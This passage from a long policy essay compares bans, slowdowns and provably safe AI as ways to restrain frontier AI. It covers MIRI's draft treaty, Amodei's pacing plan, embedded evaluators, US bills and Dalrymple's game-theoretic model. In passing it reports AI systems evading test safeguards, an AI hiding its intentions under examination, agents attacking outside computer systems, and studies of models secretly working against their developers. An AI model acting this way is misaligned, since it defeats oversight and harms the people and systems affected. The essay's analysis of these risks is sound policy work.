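*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development two years before MIRI's draft. The idea reached a much larger public in October 2025 through a one-sentence statement from the Future of Life Institute. The statement calls for a prohibition that would be lifted only with "broad scientific consensus" on safety and control and "strong public buy-in". The AI Safety Newsletter reported more than 50,000 signatories, including five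 Nobel laureates. According to Miotti, they ranged politically from Susan Rice, a former US national security adviser, to Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. Such a wide range of people could sign partly because the statement doesn't specify a computing limit or a means of enforcement.

Andrea Miotti, the founder and chief executive of ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns for a ban, published a treaty proposal in the online magazine *Persuasion* in June 2026. Under the proposal, the United States would prohibit superintelligence at home and then negotiate an international agreement, which members would enforce through export controls, sanctions and shared intelligence. Miotti argues that this is feasible because so few companies control the supply of chips. Nvidia designs most of the best ones, TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all of them, and ASML in the Netherlands is the only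 company that builds the lithography machines needed to make them.

By September 2026, legislators had proposed bans on superintelligence in both the United States and Britain (Perrigo, 2026, *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*). Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would permanently ban superintelligence in the United States and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). In Britain, more than 70 members of the House of Commons and the House of Lords asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support a ban proposed by their colleague Alex Sobel. The government answered that this was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

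Governments have asked for less than a ban. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) warns of AI systems that get round the safeguards on their tests. The leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission supported the call. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises it as a request for mandatory testing and possibly an international oversight body. *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026) reports that the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked for "responsible pacing" the same week, while President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. Trump's refusal matters more to MIRI's plan than the 21 leaders' support, because the treaty cannot begin without the United States.

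### Better algorithms and a fixed ceiling

Even a treaty that every state obeyed would weaken with time if its computing limits stayed the same. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* cites an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year. The draft treaty monitors training runs from 10^22 FLOP and prohibits them from 10^24. At the estimated rate, in about 4.2 years a 10^22 FLOP run, which needs no approval, would produce a model as capable as a 10^24 FLOP run does today. Sixteen H100s could train it in a week. To keep the chip limit equally strict, the technical body would have to lower it from sixteen H100s to one within about two and a half years.

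Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the computation required by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of average progress.

The restrictions on research are MIRI's main answer. If they slowed progress from a factor of 3 a year to a factor of 1.5, the 100-fold gap would last about eleven years. MIRI's researchers think the ban may need to last for decades, and progress would have to stay below about 17 per cent a year for the gap to last thirty years. That would be hard to achieve in a field where a few people with ordinary computers might find a better method. The head of the technical body could also lower the limits immediately, though the council would have to approve the change within thirty days. But each reduction would bring smaller clusters under the treaty, which inspectors would find harder to locate.

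Miotti treats the problem as a reason to hurry, warning that monitoring could become impossible within a few years. That makes sense, but it also means a ban agreed late might not last long. MIRI's researchers judged that their draft would be technically sufficient if states adopted it in late 2025, partly because AI systems at that time did not clearly seem able to speed up AI research much. Anthropic's promise to wait 14 days before using a new model for such research suggests that this assumption is already out of date. If existing models can help invent better algorithms, inspectors must monitor how people use them as well as what people train, which MIRI's researchers say would require much more invasive controls.

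### How a temporary ban would end

In 2023, AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued that a temporary ban could easily become permanent because nobody has an accepted way to prove a new AI system safe. An AI might hide its intentions even under close examination. Barnett doubted that developers could prove safety within decades if governments insisted on it, and a long delay would also postpone medical cures and economic growth.

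Some past moratoriums were temporary, while others led to lasting restrictions. Biologists soon lifted their 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. But Germany's three-month moratorium on nuclear power in 2011 became part of a plan to close all its reactors. An AI ban may be especially hard to lift if chips accumulate while it is in force, because developers could use them all at once and capabilities might increase suddenly. MIRI's draft could reduce this danger by letting the council cap the number of AI chips that factories make each year.

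MIRI's researchers would accept a very long ban. They think a five-year ban might reduce the risk substantially but might also be too short. They would rather have a treaty that can last too long than one that ends too soon. The draft treaty has no expiry date. Members would review it every three years, but any amendment would need the council's consensus, so either the United States or China could keep the ban in force after everyone else wanted it lifted.

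Supporters can also reply that they are not asking for strict proof. In their commentary on the draft, MIRI's researchers suggest lifting the restrictions once researchers have spent years successfully solving alignment problems and agree that their methods work. They also want strong controls on misuse and a globally monitored project to develop the technology. The Future of Life Institute's statement calls for scientific consensus, which can form without such proof. Biologists resumed their DNA experiments under safety guidelines without proof that the experiments were harmless.

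Accepting a good record with weaker AI as grounds for lifting the ban would make it easier to lift, but also easier to lift by mistake. Such a record is a kind of test result, and a superintelligence might behave differently once it no longer needed to pass tests. Scientists who took that possibility seriously would probably want stronger evidence before they agreed that it was safe, and the strongest kind available is a proof based on a credible world model. In practice, then, a ban "until proven safe" makes proof the condition for lifting it. People who work on provably safe AI would be developing what is needed to meet that condition, and the ban would give them time to do it.

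The ban could be relaxed gradually. The technical body can authorise large training runs for safe purposes, so a developer could offer a proof certificate as evidence that a medical system, for example, deserves an exception. But governments would then have to settle questions they could postpone under a computing limit, including which world model to trust and who writes the safety specification. A proof also could not show that the statement's other condition, public support, had been met.

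### What a ban requires

| Measure | MIRI's draft treaty |
|---|---|
| Who must take part | The United States and China first, then every state that could make AI chips or assemble a large cluster |
| What they give up | Larger training runs, some AI and chip research, the benefits of more capable AI and, for the United States, its technological lead |
| What somebody must check | Where large clusters are, what they compute, where new chips go and what researchers work on |
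| How the parties stop breaches | By withholding chips, then with sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or military strikes |
| How long it lasts | No fixed end, and potentially decades |

The ban in MIRI's draft would require about as much participation, for about as long, as the strong version of provably safe AI, but it would require less at the start. It could begin with inspectors monitoring existing chips, while the chip rule needs hardware with built-in proof checkers. People could also keep using today's models, which an immediate chip rule would shut off because they carry no proofs. A company that earns its money from existing models could therefore accept MIRI's draft much more easily than the chip rule, but one whose investors are funding the next model would oppose both.

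## The case for slowing AI development

A slowdown would let companies keep building more capable AI, but with more time between advances. Its supporters want that time for safety research, for outsiders to check what companies are doing, and for the public to decide how society should use the technology. Companies would keep their products and most of their plans, so they would give up less than under a ban. But they would still reach the same capabilities later, and the delay helps only if people use it well.

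*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) argues that building advanced AI safely takes three abilities: making each new level of capability safe, judging how dangerous the next level will be, and holding back when it is too dangerous. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity. If making the next system safe takes two years and companies would otherwise build it in one, someone must delay it for a year or everyone must take the risk. AI systems that do safety research might shorten the two years, but they would still need some time. Carlsmith thinks that people who accept that such situations could arise, yet oppose restraint, are in effect planning to die in them.

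There is a strong case for being able to slow AI development, which Carlsmith calls "building the brakes", and a weaker case for slowing it at any particular moment. Carlsmith worries most that international restraint would concentrate power and let authoritarian governments gain ground. A badly run slowdown could also provoke a backlash, or let unused advances accumulate and then reach an unprepared society all at once.

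### The 2023 pause letter and the turn to pacing

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The institute asked every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months, but no leading company did.

Amodei still thinks the idea made little sense at the time, because nobody could have used the extra months well. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree. Studying them to learn how to control dangerous AI would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology.

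Two developments changed Amodei's mind about slowing down. AI progress sped up sharply from about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI had become good at helping to build the next generation of AI. Then OpenAI's agents attacked outside computer systems. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Researchers can also now study plenty of real misbehaviour in current models, so Amodei now believes that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

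The bacteria comparison is persuasive about laboratory research, but less so about the other purposes of a pause. The 2023 letter asked laboratories to spend the six months writing shared safety rules that independent experts would audit. They could have started writing those rules without a dangerous model to study. Three and a half years later, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledged that there were still no standards for what evaluators inside a company should see or how they should report it.

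In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still opposes a full stop, calling stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are great and safe development is possible. Amodei adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe development was impossible, as most people who favour a ban already do.

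The proposed delays may also be too short. Gould and Bostock estimate that a 60-day wait would produce a 126-day delay. If the delay grew in proportion to the wait, gaining a full year would require a wait of nearly six months for every model, and Anthropic's 14 days would gain about one month.

### Amodei's three steps

Amodei's plan has three steps, and each needs the consent of more parties than the one before.

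| Step | Whose consent it needs | Progress by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | One company at a time | Anthropic and OpenAI have let evaluators in, on different terms |
| Coordination within democracies | Every frontier company in democratic countries, and their governments | Six companies have signed a voluntary accord on safety checks, and Congress is considering three bills |
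| Global coordination | Democratic and authoritarian governments, above all the United States and China | The White House has taken steps to set up a US–China hotline for reporting incidents |

Embedded evaluators have access much like an employee's. They check whether a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products. Amodei cites banking as a precedent, where regulators sometimes station supervisors alongside a bank's own staff. Evaluators help with pacing mainly because a company's rivals are more likely to believe it is holding back if an outsider can confirm it. They don't slow development by themselves.

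In the second step, frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked" progress. Any one of them could spoil the arrangement by refusing. The agreement might also be illegal, because American competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to restrict output, and a deal to delay better models could look very much like that. Amodei says only that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support. A government could remove most of the difficulty by imposing the same limit on every company by law, so that the companies would not need to make a deal. But the step would then also need a legislature's consent.

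A shared testing body would probably raise fewer legal problems than a shared limit on the pace of development. *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) describes a proposal from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for a body that would test frontier models from across the industry. Other AI leaders endorsed the proposal, but as of August, Siegler found no formal agreement to slow down.

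While governments pursue the third step, Amodei would keep American export controls on China. They protect the American lead and give Washington something to bargain with, but they also give Beijing a reason to suspect that pacing is meant to keep China behind.

Some critics think the plan starts with too small a group. A June 2026 reply to an earlier Amodei essay, *the limits of a coalition of democracies*, argues that if the risks are as large as Amodei describes, a single coalition cannot govern them. The reply proposes giving the power to certify and restrict the most dangerous systems to a body with wider legitimacy, working alongside the United Nations. States most exposed to biological and cyber attacks would have a central role in setting the standards. That would be fairer to those states, but many more governments would have to agree before anyone slowed down.

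### How much time a leader can gain alone

A company or country that slows down alone will eventually lose its lead. MIRI's researchers estimated in 2025 that the nearest Chinese company was about six months behind the United States. If American companies halved their pace while Chinese companies kept theirs, China would close the gap by half a month every month and catch up after twelve. The Americans would make six months' worth of progress in that time, so slowing down would have given them six extra months for safety work.

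A gentler slowdown gains no more time. At 80 per cent of the usual pace, the Americans' six-month lead would last 30 months, during which they would make 24 months' worth of progress, so they would again gain six months. A complete stop would use up the lead in six months and gain the same amount of time. In general, if the lead is L months and the leader works at a fraction s of its usual pace, the lead lasts L/(1 − s) months, and the leader gains a share 1 − s of that time, which is always L. A leader can therefore choose how quickly to use up its lead, but it cannot gain more time than the lead without falling behind.

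The same applies between companies in one country. If a company is one month ahead of its nearest competitor, it can gain at most one month by slowing down on its own. This assumes that the follower's speed doesn't depend on the leader's. To the extent that followers progress by copying the leader, they will slow down too, and the time gained will be longer.

Amodei answers the objection that careful companies lose ground by arguing that competition can spread good behaviour, in what Amodei calls a "Race to the Top". When recruits join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and after a few such messages those companies become much more interested in the practice. Amodei concedes that this works better for a leading company, and that leading also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier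 Essay*, objects that Anthropic is therefore running two races, to superintelligence and to good practice, and drawing its competitors into both.

Events in autumn 2026 give each of them some support. Others quickly copied Anthropic's promise of embedded evaluators. But in November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing AI twice as quickly as it had the year before. This breaks no promise, since Amodei never offered to slow Anthropic down much unilaterally. But it suggests that competition spreads precautions much more easily when they require little sacrifice than when they require a lot.

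### What companies had done by December 2026

On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" at OpenAI too. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes a one-page document with "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. President Trump called it "morally binding", but Kanchwala (2026) notes in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* that it creates no legal obligations. Amodei signed it and called it "a start". Basu sums it up as telling companies to press ahead and police themselves, so it supports Amodei's first step but does little for the second.

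Anthropic acted first. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, had begun receiving employee-like access. Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to spend at least $1 billion over five years to build up this kind of evaluation.

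OpenAI followed on 16 November with a narrower pilot. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months, studying whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but says the terms fall short of Altman's promise.

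The main complaint is that assessors have limited access to staff. They need OpenAI's involvement to have a substantive conversation with any employee it has not approved in advance, and none can read the company's internal messages. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees at all. Apollo can publish what it learns in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo can report that OpenAI refused to confirm something. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

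Even when an outside evaluator has very good access to an AI developer, the public does not see much of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic allowed METR to publish its main conclusions about risk, but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. That is a reasonable concern for anyone worried about a race, but it means that a competitor deciding whether to slow down would have to take METR's word for what Anthropic is doing.

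### A slowdown that starts when the evidence demands it

States might be more willing to commit in advance to pausing AI development if the pause would take effect only when someone found a serious danger. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a conditional treaty of this kind. The treaty would require audits of any model trained with more than an agreed amount of computation, and of the developer's risk management and security against theft. An international network of government AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risk were unacceptable.

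Negotiators would have to agree on a compute threshold, and existing proposals for international agreements range from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, a factor of ten thousand. The threshold would have to fall as algorithms improved, like the limits in MIRI's draft. Deciding what evidence should trigger a pause would be harder, because small changes in a test's wording can significantly alter a model's score and nobody can anticipate every dangerous ability. Britain's AI Security Institute has said that tests cannot currently certify a system as safe.

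Existing tests are also poor at showing that an AI system is dangerous. A model that fails a test of biological knowledge probably can't help anyone make a biological weapon, but passing the test doesn't show that a model could help a novice make one. Scholefield and colleagues report one researcher's suggestion that governments design tests that would unambiguously persuade policymakers and the public, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make such a weapon with an AI's help. Others argue that developers should have to provide positive evidence of safety, as companies in other high-risk industries do.

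The burden of proof matters more here than the threshold. METR found that much of its evidence about Anthropic had several plausible interpretations, and other auditors will often be in the same position. If the institutes must prove danger before they can order a pause, development continues when the evidence is ambiguous, and a pause may come too late. If developers must instead prove safety before they can continue, the same evidence stops them, and the treaty works like a ban with exemptions.

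### Bills in Congress and a British plan for the G20

Amodei's second essay moves much of the plan from voluntary agreement into law. It proposes legislation that would require risk assessments, testing, auditing and embedded evaluators. The legislation would also set speed limits to prevent AI from taking over its own development entirely, and would control the pace of frontier development more generally. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei says that a federal law should mostly set a minimum that states can exceed, and that obeying it should not shield companies from lawsuits.

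By 4 December 2026 members of Congress had put forward three major proposals, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in how far they would go:

- The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards.
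- The MONITOR Act would require a company to obtain approval before it releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

None of the three proposals was law, but the politics had moved quickly. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reported in July that the FRONTIER Act's sponsors wanted uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules. By December, none of the three would override stronger state laws.

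The MONITOR Act's approval rule would not necessarily slow the process that worries Amodei most, because the rule covers release and a company can use an unreleased model to help build the next one. The SAFE AI Act comes much closer to pacing, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start, so they would have come into force in mid-2028 even if Congress had passed the act in December. In his warning about a swarm taking over the internet, Amodei gave a date 6 to 12 months after September 2026. Meanwhile, a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

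Carlsmith is more hopeful about domestic regulation than about international agreement, though not very hopeful about either. The most prominent new diplomatic plan is Britain's proposed "Manchester Compact", which the UK Prime Minister's Office announced on 30 November 2026 in *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Andy Burnham warned that AI might soon start improving itself without human direction, and said Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek the compact. It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI.

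The G20 includes the United States and China, so the compact could cover the countries that matter for Amodei's third step. But none of the compact's four subjects is a limit on the speed of AI development. Business Quarter reported in December, in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, that Burnham wants international principles before a dedicated British law. If other governments also wait for the compact, they could delay the national rules that a slowdown needs first.

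### Why a pace is hard to define

A ceiling on training can be a single number, such as the 10^24 FLOP in MIRI's draft treaty. A limit on the pace of AI development would have to specify an amount of progress per year, but there is no agreed unit for progress in AI, and developers could get around a limit based on any of the obvious substitutes.

Governments could require a waiting period between models. Companies would then have a reason to make each new model a bigger improvement on the last, and to argue that smaller improvements are not new models.

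They could instead limit how fast training computation grows. Suppose that companies would otherwise use four times as much each year, and that better algorithms make each calculation three times as useful each year, an estimate that MIRI's researchers cite. Effective computation would then grow twelvefold a year, or threefold if the amount of computation were frozen. The freeze would cut progress from about 3.6 doublings a year to 1.6, a reduction of a little more than half. The remaining progress would be difficult to slow because, as Carlsmith points out, algorithmic research is much harder to monitor than chips.

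The most direct approach would be to limit how much AI speeds up AI research, since that is what Amodei most wants to control. METR's assessment is the best evidence so far of whether outsiders could measure this speedup. METR had unusually good access to a company that wanted the assessment to happen, yet both METR's and Anthropic's researchers remained significantly uncertain about what the evidence meant. Inspectors in a rival state's laboratories would be unlikely to do better.

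A rough limit may still be worth having within one country, where a regulator can settle disputes and close loopholes as companies find them. Between rival states, any loophole could lead one state to accuse another of cheating.

### Slowdowns on the five measures

The coordination burden of a slowdown depends mostly on how many parties slow down together.

| Measure | One company | One country's industry | Rival states |
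|---|---|---|---|
| Who must take part | The company | Every frontier developer in the country, and its government | The United States, China and any other state with frontier developers |
| What they give up | Some revenue, privacy and part of its lead | Some speed, and part of the country's lead | Some speed, secrecy and the chance to pull ahead |
| What somebody must check | Whether the company keeps its own promises | Every developer's progress, by a common measure | Progress inside laboratories that each state wants to keep secret |
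| How the parties stop breaches | Evaluators' reports and bad publicity | Fines, lawsuits and refusal of approval | Sanctions, chip controls and the threat to speed up again |
| How long it lasts | Until the company's lead runs out, or longer if it accepts falling behind | Until the law changes or foreign rivals catch up | Until safety methods catch up, with a fresh decision at each new level of capability |

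The approach in the first column needs almost no coordination and has already begun at Anthropic, but it gains the least time. A slowdown among rival states could gain years, though it would need nearly the same participants as a ban.

A slowdown would also need institutions that a ban could postpone. Carlsmith distinguishes "red-lighting", which simply halts progress, from "green-lighting", which means approving further steps once they are safe enough. A ban can begin with only red-lighting, but a slowdown needs green-lighting from the start, so several governments would have to evaluate each new system together. Carlsmith doubts that they could easily do this without sharing algorithms and other secrets. That would be a lot to ask of states that are still competing, and it could help the slower ones catch up. Rivals might therefore find a ban easier to operate than a slowdown, even though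 each would have to give up more to join it.

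## When rivals would agree to use only provably safe AI

Whether a state joins an agreement depends on what it gives up and what it expects to happen if it stays out. David Dalrymple, first author of the guaranteed safe AI framework, quantified that comparison in *Safeguarded AI: constructing guaranteed safety*, the 2024 thesis that launched ARIA's research programme. The programme has since changed course, but the thesis's game model still helps to work out when rivals would prefer restraint to racing.

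### Two players and a long wait

Two players, such as two states, each choose once between two options. The first is mainstream AI, building the most capable systems without safety proofs. The second is, for T years, to use powerful AI only where it comes with a safety guarantee, and to use these provably safe systems to strengthen the world's defences against rogue AI. Once the defences are good enough, everyone can safely release unconstrained AI and enjoy its full value.

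Restraint therefore costs something only during the T years. Dalrymple writes α₀ for the share of unconstrained AI's annual value that provably safe systems would earn in the meantime. The share of the total value that a restrained player keeps is then

α = α₀(1 − γ^T) + γ^T

where γ is what one pound received a year from now is worth today. Dalrymple sets it at 1/1.0533, because the main American interest rate was then 5.33 per cent. At that rate, the first ten years account for about 40 per cent of the present value of a benefit that lasts forever. A player that earned nothing at all for ten years would still keep the other 60 per cent.

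The remaining assumptions are about winning, losing and accidents:

- Winning the race with mainstream AI that works as intended is worth 1, and an accident is worth 0 to both players.
- Mainstream AI causes an accident 50 per cent of the time, and provably safe AI 0.6 per cent of the time.
- Players who choose the same option are equally likely to win. A restrained player wins against a mainstream rival only 5 per cent of the time.
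- A player that loses to a rival's mainstream AI keeps 10 per cent of the value. One that loses to provably safe AI keeps 99 per cent of what the winner gets, because Dalrymple expects countries to develop it together.

The 50 per cent is not a forecast. Dalrymple chose it as the least confident estimate available.

### One case worked through

The appendix to the thesis takes T as 10 years and α₀ as 16.9 per cent, which makes α about 0.66. The four payoffs follow:

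- **Both restrain themselves.** Each gets about 0.66, whoever wins, less a little for the small chance of an accident. To two decimal places this is still 0.66.
- **One races alone.** It wins 95 per cent of the time and avoids an accident in half of those cases, which is worth 0.475. In the other 5 per cent it loses to a provably safe rival and still does well, which adds 0.03. The total is 0.51.
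- **Both race.** Half the time there is an accident. Otherwise a player has an even chance of getting 1 or 0.1, so the average is 0.275.
- **One restrains itself while the other races.** Its small chance of winning is worth 0.03, and what it keeps after losing is worth about 0.05, for a total of 0.08.

The game is a stag hunt, in which each player does best by matching its rival's choice. If the rival shows restraint, a player gets 0.66 for restraint and 0.51 for racing. If the rival races, the player gets 0.08 for restraint and 0.275 for racing.

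For other values of α, mutual restraint is worth about 0.99α, racing alone is worth about 0.475 + 0.05α, and a mutual race is still worth 0.275. The game is therefore a deadlock when α is below about 0.28, a prisoner's dilemma when α is between about 0.28 and 0.505, and a stag hunt when α is above about 0.505.

Dalrymple plots three points and hopes research can show that the wait would be under 15 years and the interim share over 5 per cent. Putting these numbers into the formula gives the following results.

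| Point | Years needed | Interim share (α₀) | Overall share (α) | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current perception | 30 | 3% | 0.23 | Deadlock |
| Perception after a successful programme | 13 | 6% | 0.54 | Stag hunt |
| Reality after a successful programme | 10 | 20% | 0.68 | Stag hunt |
| Exactly on both goals | 15 | 5% | 0.49 | Prisoner's dilemma |

So a programme could narrowly meet both goals and still leave rivals in a prisoner's dilemma. To avoid that, the wait would have to be about 14 years or less if the interim share were 5 per cent, or the share would have to be at least 8.6 per cent if the wait were 15 years.

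An accessible edition of the thesis describes the regions of the plot differently. It defines the stag hunt region as 14 years or less and an economic share above 50 per cent, which would exclude both points that Dalrymple places there. The formula supports Dalrymple's placement. The percentages in the description are close to the thresholds for the overall share, so its writer probably mixed up α and α₀.

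### Patience matters more than early profits

Even if provably safe AI earned nothing in the interim, the game would still be a stag hunt for any wait up to 13.1 years. Dalrymple gave a similar figure of about 12 years in the Future of Life Institute Podcast's *David Dalrymple on Safeguarded, Transformative AI*. He also argued that nobody would agree to give up all the growth AI offers, but that restraint becomes viable if provably safe systems can cover 15 per cent of the economy. In the model, an interim share of 15 per cent extends the longest acceptable wait from 13.1 years to 16.8, which changes the outcome only if the research takes between about 13 and 17 years.

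The discount rate has a much larger effect. A government that discounted the future at 1 per cent a year would accept a wait of up to 69 years even with no interim earnings, while a company whose investors expect 10 per cent would accept only seven. Dalrymple's point that rates for social decisions may fall, as they have begun to in climate policy, therefore matters more to the argument than the profits from safer power grids. It also suggests governments would agree to wait more readily than companies.

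### Trust, and a share in the winnings

Agreement is possible in a stag hunt, but not easy. In the worked case, a player should restrain itself only if it is at least 57 per cent sure that its rival will. At the point with 13 years and 6 per cent, which is also a stag hunt, it must be at least 87 per cent sure, because mutual restraint is then only slightly better than racing alone.

The result also depends heavily on assuming that the loser of a provably safe race keeps 99 per cent of what the winner gets. If it kept only 10 per cent, as it does after losing to mainstream AI, mutual restraint in the worked case would be worth 0.36 instead of 0.66. Racing alone would be worth more, at 0.48, so the stag hunt would become a prisoner's dilemma. The game remains a stag hunt only if the loser keeps at least about half.

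A proof certificate gives the loser no claim to the winnings. The states would have to negotiate an agreement to share them, and the winner would have to honour that agreement after it no longer needed anyone's cooperation. This is probably the weakest part of Dalrymple's argument, because the model assumes the kind of commitment that rivals find hardest to make.

### More players, unequal leads and doubts about the danger

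With five players instead of two, an all-out race would be worth only 0.14 to each, because each would win less often. Each player would therefore have more reason to want an agreement, but would also have to trust more rivals. If the other payoffs stayed the same, a player would have to think each of its four rivals about 87 per cent likely to hold back, compared with 57 per cent when there is only one rival. Roussel and colleagues likewise expect additional players to make a moratorium harder to sustain.

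Dalrymple also assumes that the players are evenly matched. If one of them instead won 80 per cent of the time when both chose the same option, a mutual race would be worth 0.41 to the leader and 0.14 to the laggard. The leader would prefer mutual restraint only if α were above 0.41, whereas the laggard would prefer it if α were above 0.14. With no interim earnings, the leader would accept at most 17 years.

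In Roussel and colleagues' model, the laggard is less willing to pause than the leader. Each state either pauses, which removes the risk, or races, which carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe if it wins. If the winner takes everything and there is moderate uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence, their formulas imply that two evenly matched states can sustain a mutual pause when each regards a catastrophe as at least 0.76 times as bad as a safe victory is good. If the leader has a 90 per cent chance of winning, it will pause whatever the laggard does, but the laggard will race unless it regards a catastrophe as at least 2.2 times as bad as victory is good. Roussel and colleagues call this situation "Subversion".

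The two models reach different conclusions because they assume different agreements. A pause leaves the laggard behind, while Dalrymple's version of provably safe AI gives it an almost equal share of the gains. Negotiators could therefore use the terms of the agreement to choose, to some extent, whether they would have to persuade the leader or the laggard. In *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), the leader shares other discoveries in return for the laggard's promise not to pursue a particular technology. Such a pact can sometimes be self-enforcing, but when the rewards of being ahead are high, it works only for some sizes of lead.

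Players may also disagree about the danger. In the worked case, a state that puts the chance of an accident with mainstream AI below 34 per cent should race whatever its rival does. One such sceptic is enough to prevent agreement, because a rival that takes the danger seriously still does better by racing than by holding back alone. The threshold is lower for more patient states, falling to about 9 per cent at a discount rate of 1 per cent.

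Differences of this kind help explain why researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, reach different conclusions. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, describes the game as a prisoner's dilemma. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) finds that including existential risks that build up over time in the model could create the conditions for cooperation.

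The same inspections would reassure some states and deter others from cheating in secret. A state in a stag hunt gains nothing by cheating, even if nobody catches it, but fear that a rival is cheating may push its confidence in the rival's compliance below 57 per cent. A sceptical state that puts the chance of an accident at 20 per cent would gain by cheating undetected, since it values racing alone at 0.79 and complying at 0.66. If getting caught led to an open race, which the sceptic values at 0.44, inspectors would have to catch at least 39 per cent of cheats to make compliance worthwhile.

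Better information can also reduce safety. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) find that states that learn their rivals' true capabilities compete less if the gap is large, but drastically cut safety if it is small.

### A ban and a slowdown in the same model

Dalrymple does not apply the model to a ban or a slowdown, but both can be described by how much value they preserve, for how long, and how safe AI is when everybody complies. The comparison below is an illustration that uses invented figures for the bans and the slowdown, and everything else is the same as in the worked case. The percentages beside "stag hunt" show how sure a player must be that its rival will hold back. In the last column, the loser keeps 10 per cent of what the winner gets.

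| Arrangement | Value kept meanwhile | Years | Chance of an accident | If rivals share the gains | If the winner keeps most of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provably safe AI only | 17% | 10 | 0.6% | Stag hunt (57%) | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Ten-year ban | 2% | 10 | 0.6% | Stag hunt (68%) | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Thirty-year ban | 2% | 30 | 0.6% | Deadlock | Deadlock |
| Five-year slowdown | 60% | 5 | 30% | Stag hunt (61%) | Prisoner's dilemma |

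A ten-year ban is worth almost as much as ten years of provably safe AI, because most of the value arrives after the tenth year either way. This comparison favours the ban, since it assumes that researchers use the ten years to make AI just as safe. If the chance of an accident were still above about 17 per cent when the ban ended, the rivals would be in a prisoner's dilemma even if they shared the gains. With the slowdown, the remaining risk could be as high as about 45 per cent before this happened, because the slowdown sacrifices so little value.

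The thirty-year ban fails badly under these inputs, but few people who want a ban that long would accept them. With a 90 per cent chance of an accident from mainstream AI, or a discount rate of 1 per cent, the ban also becomes a stag hunt, provided that the rivals share the gains. Much of the disagreement about whether states could ever agree to a long ban is therefore about how dangerous AI is and how much the distant future matters.

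The last column is probably more realistic for a slowdown, because companies and countries that slow down are still competing to win. A ban postpones the question of who gets what until someone lifts the ban. With provably safe AI, rivals face that question at the start, which makes negotiations harder but gives them a chance to settle it while they still need each other.

### Grace's case against the arms-race model

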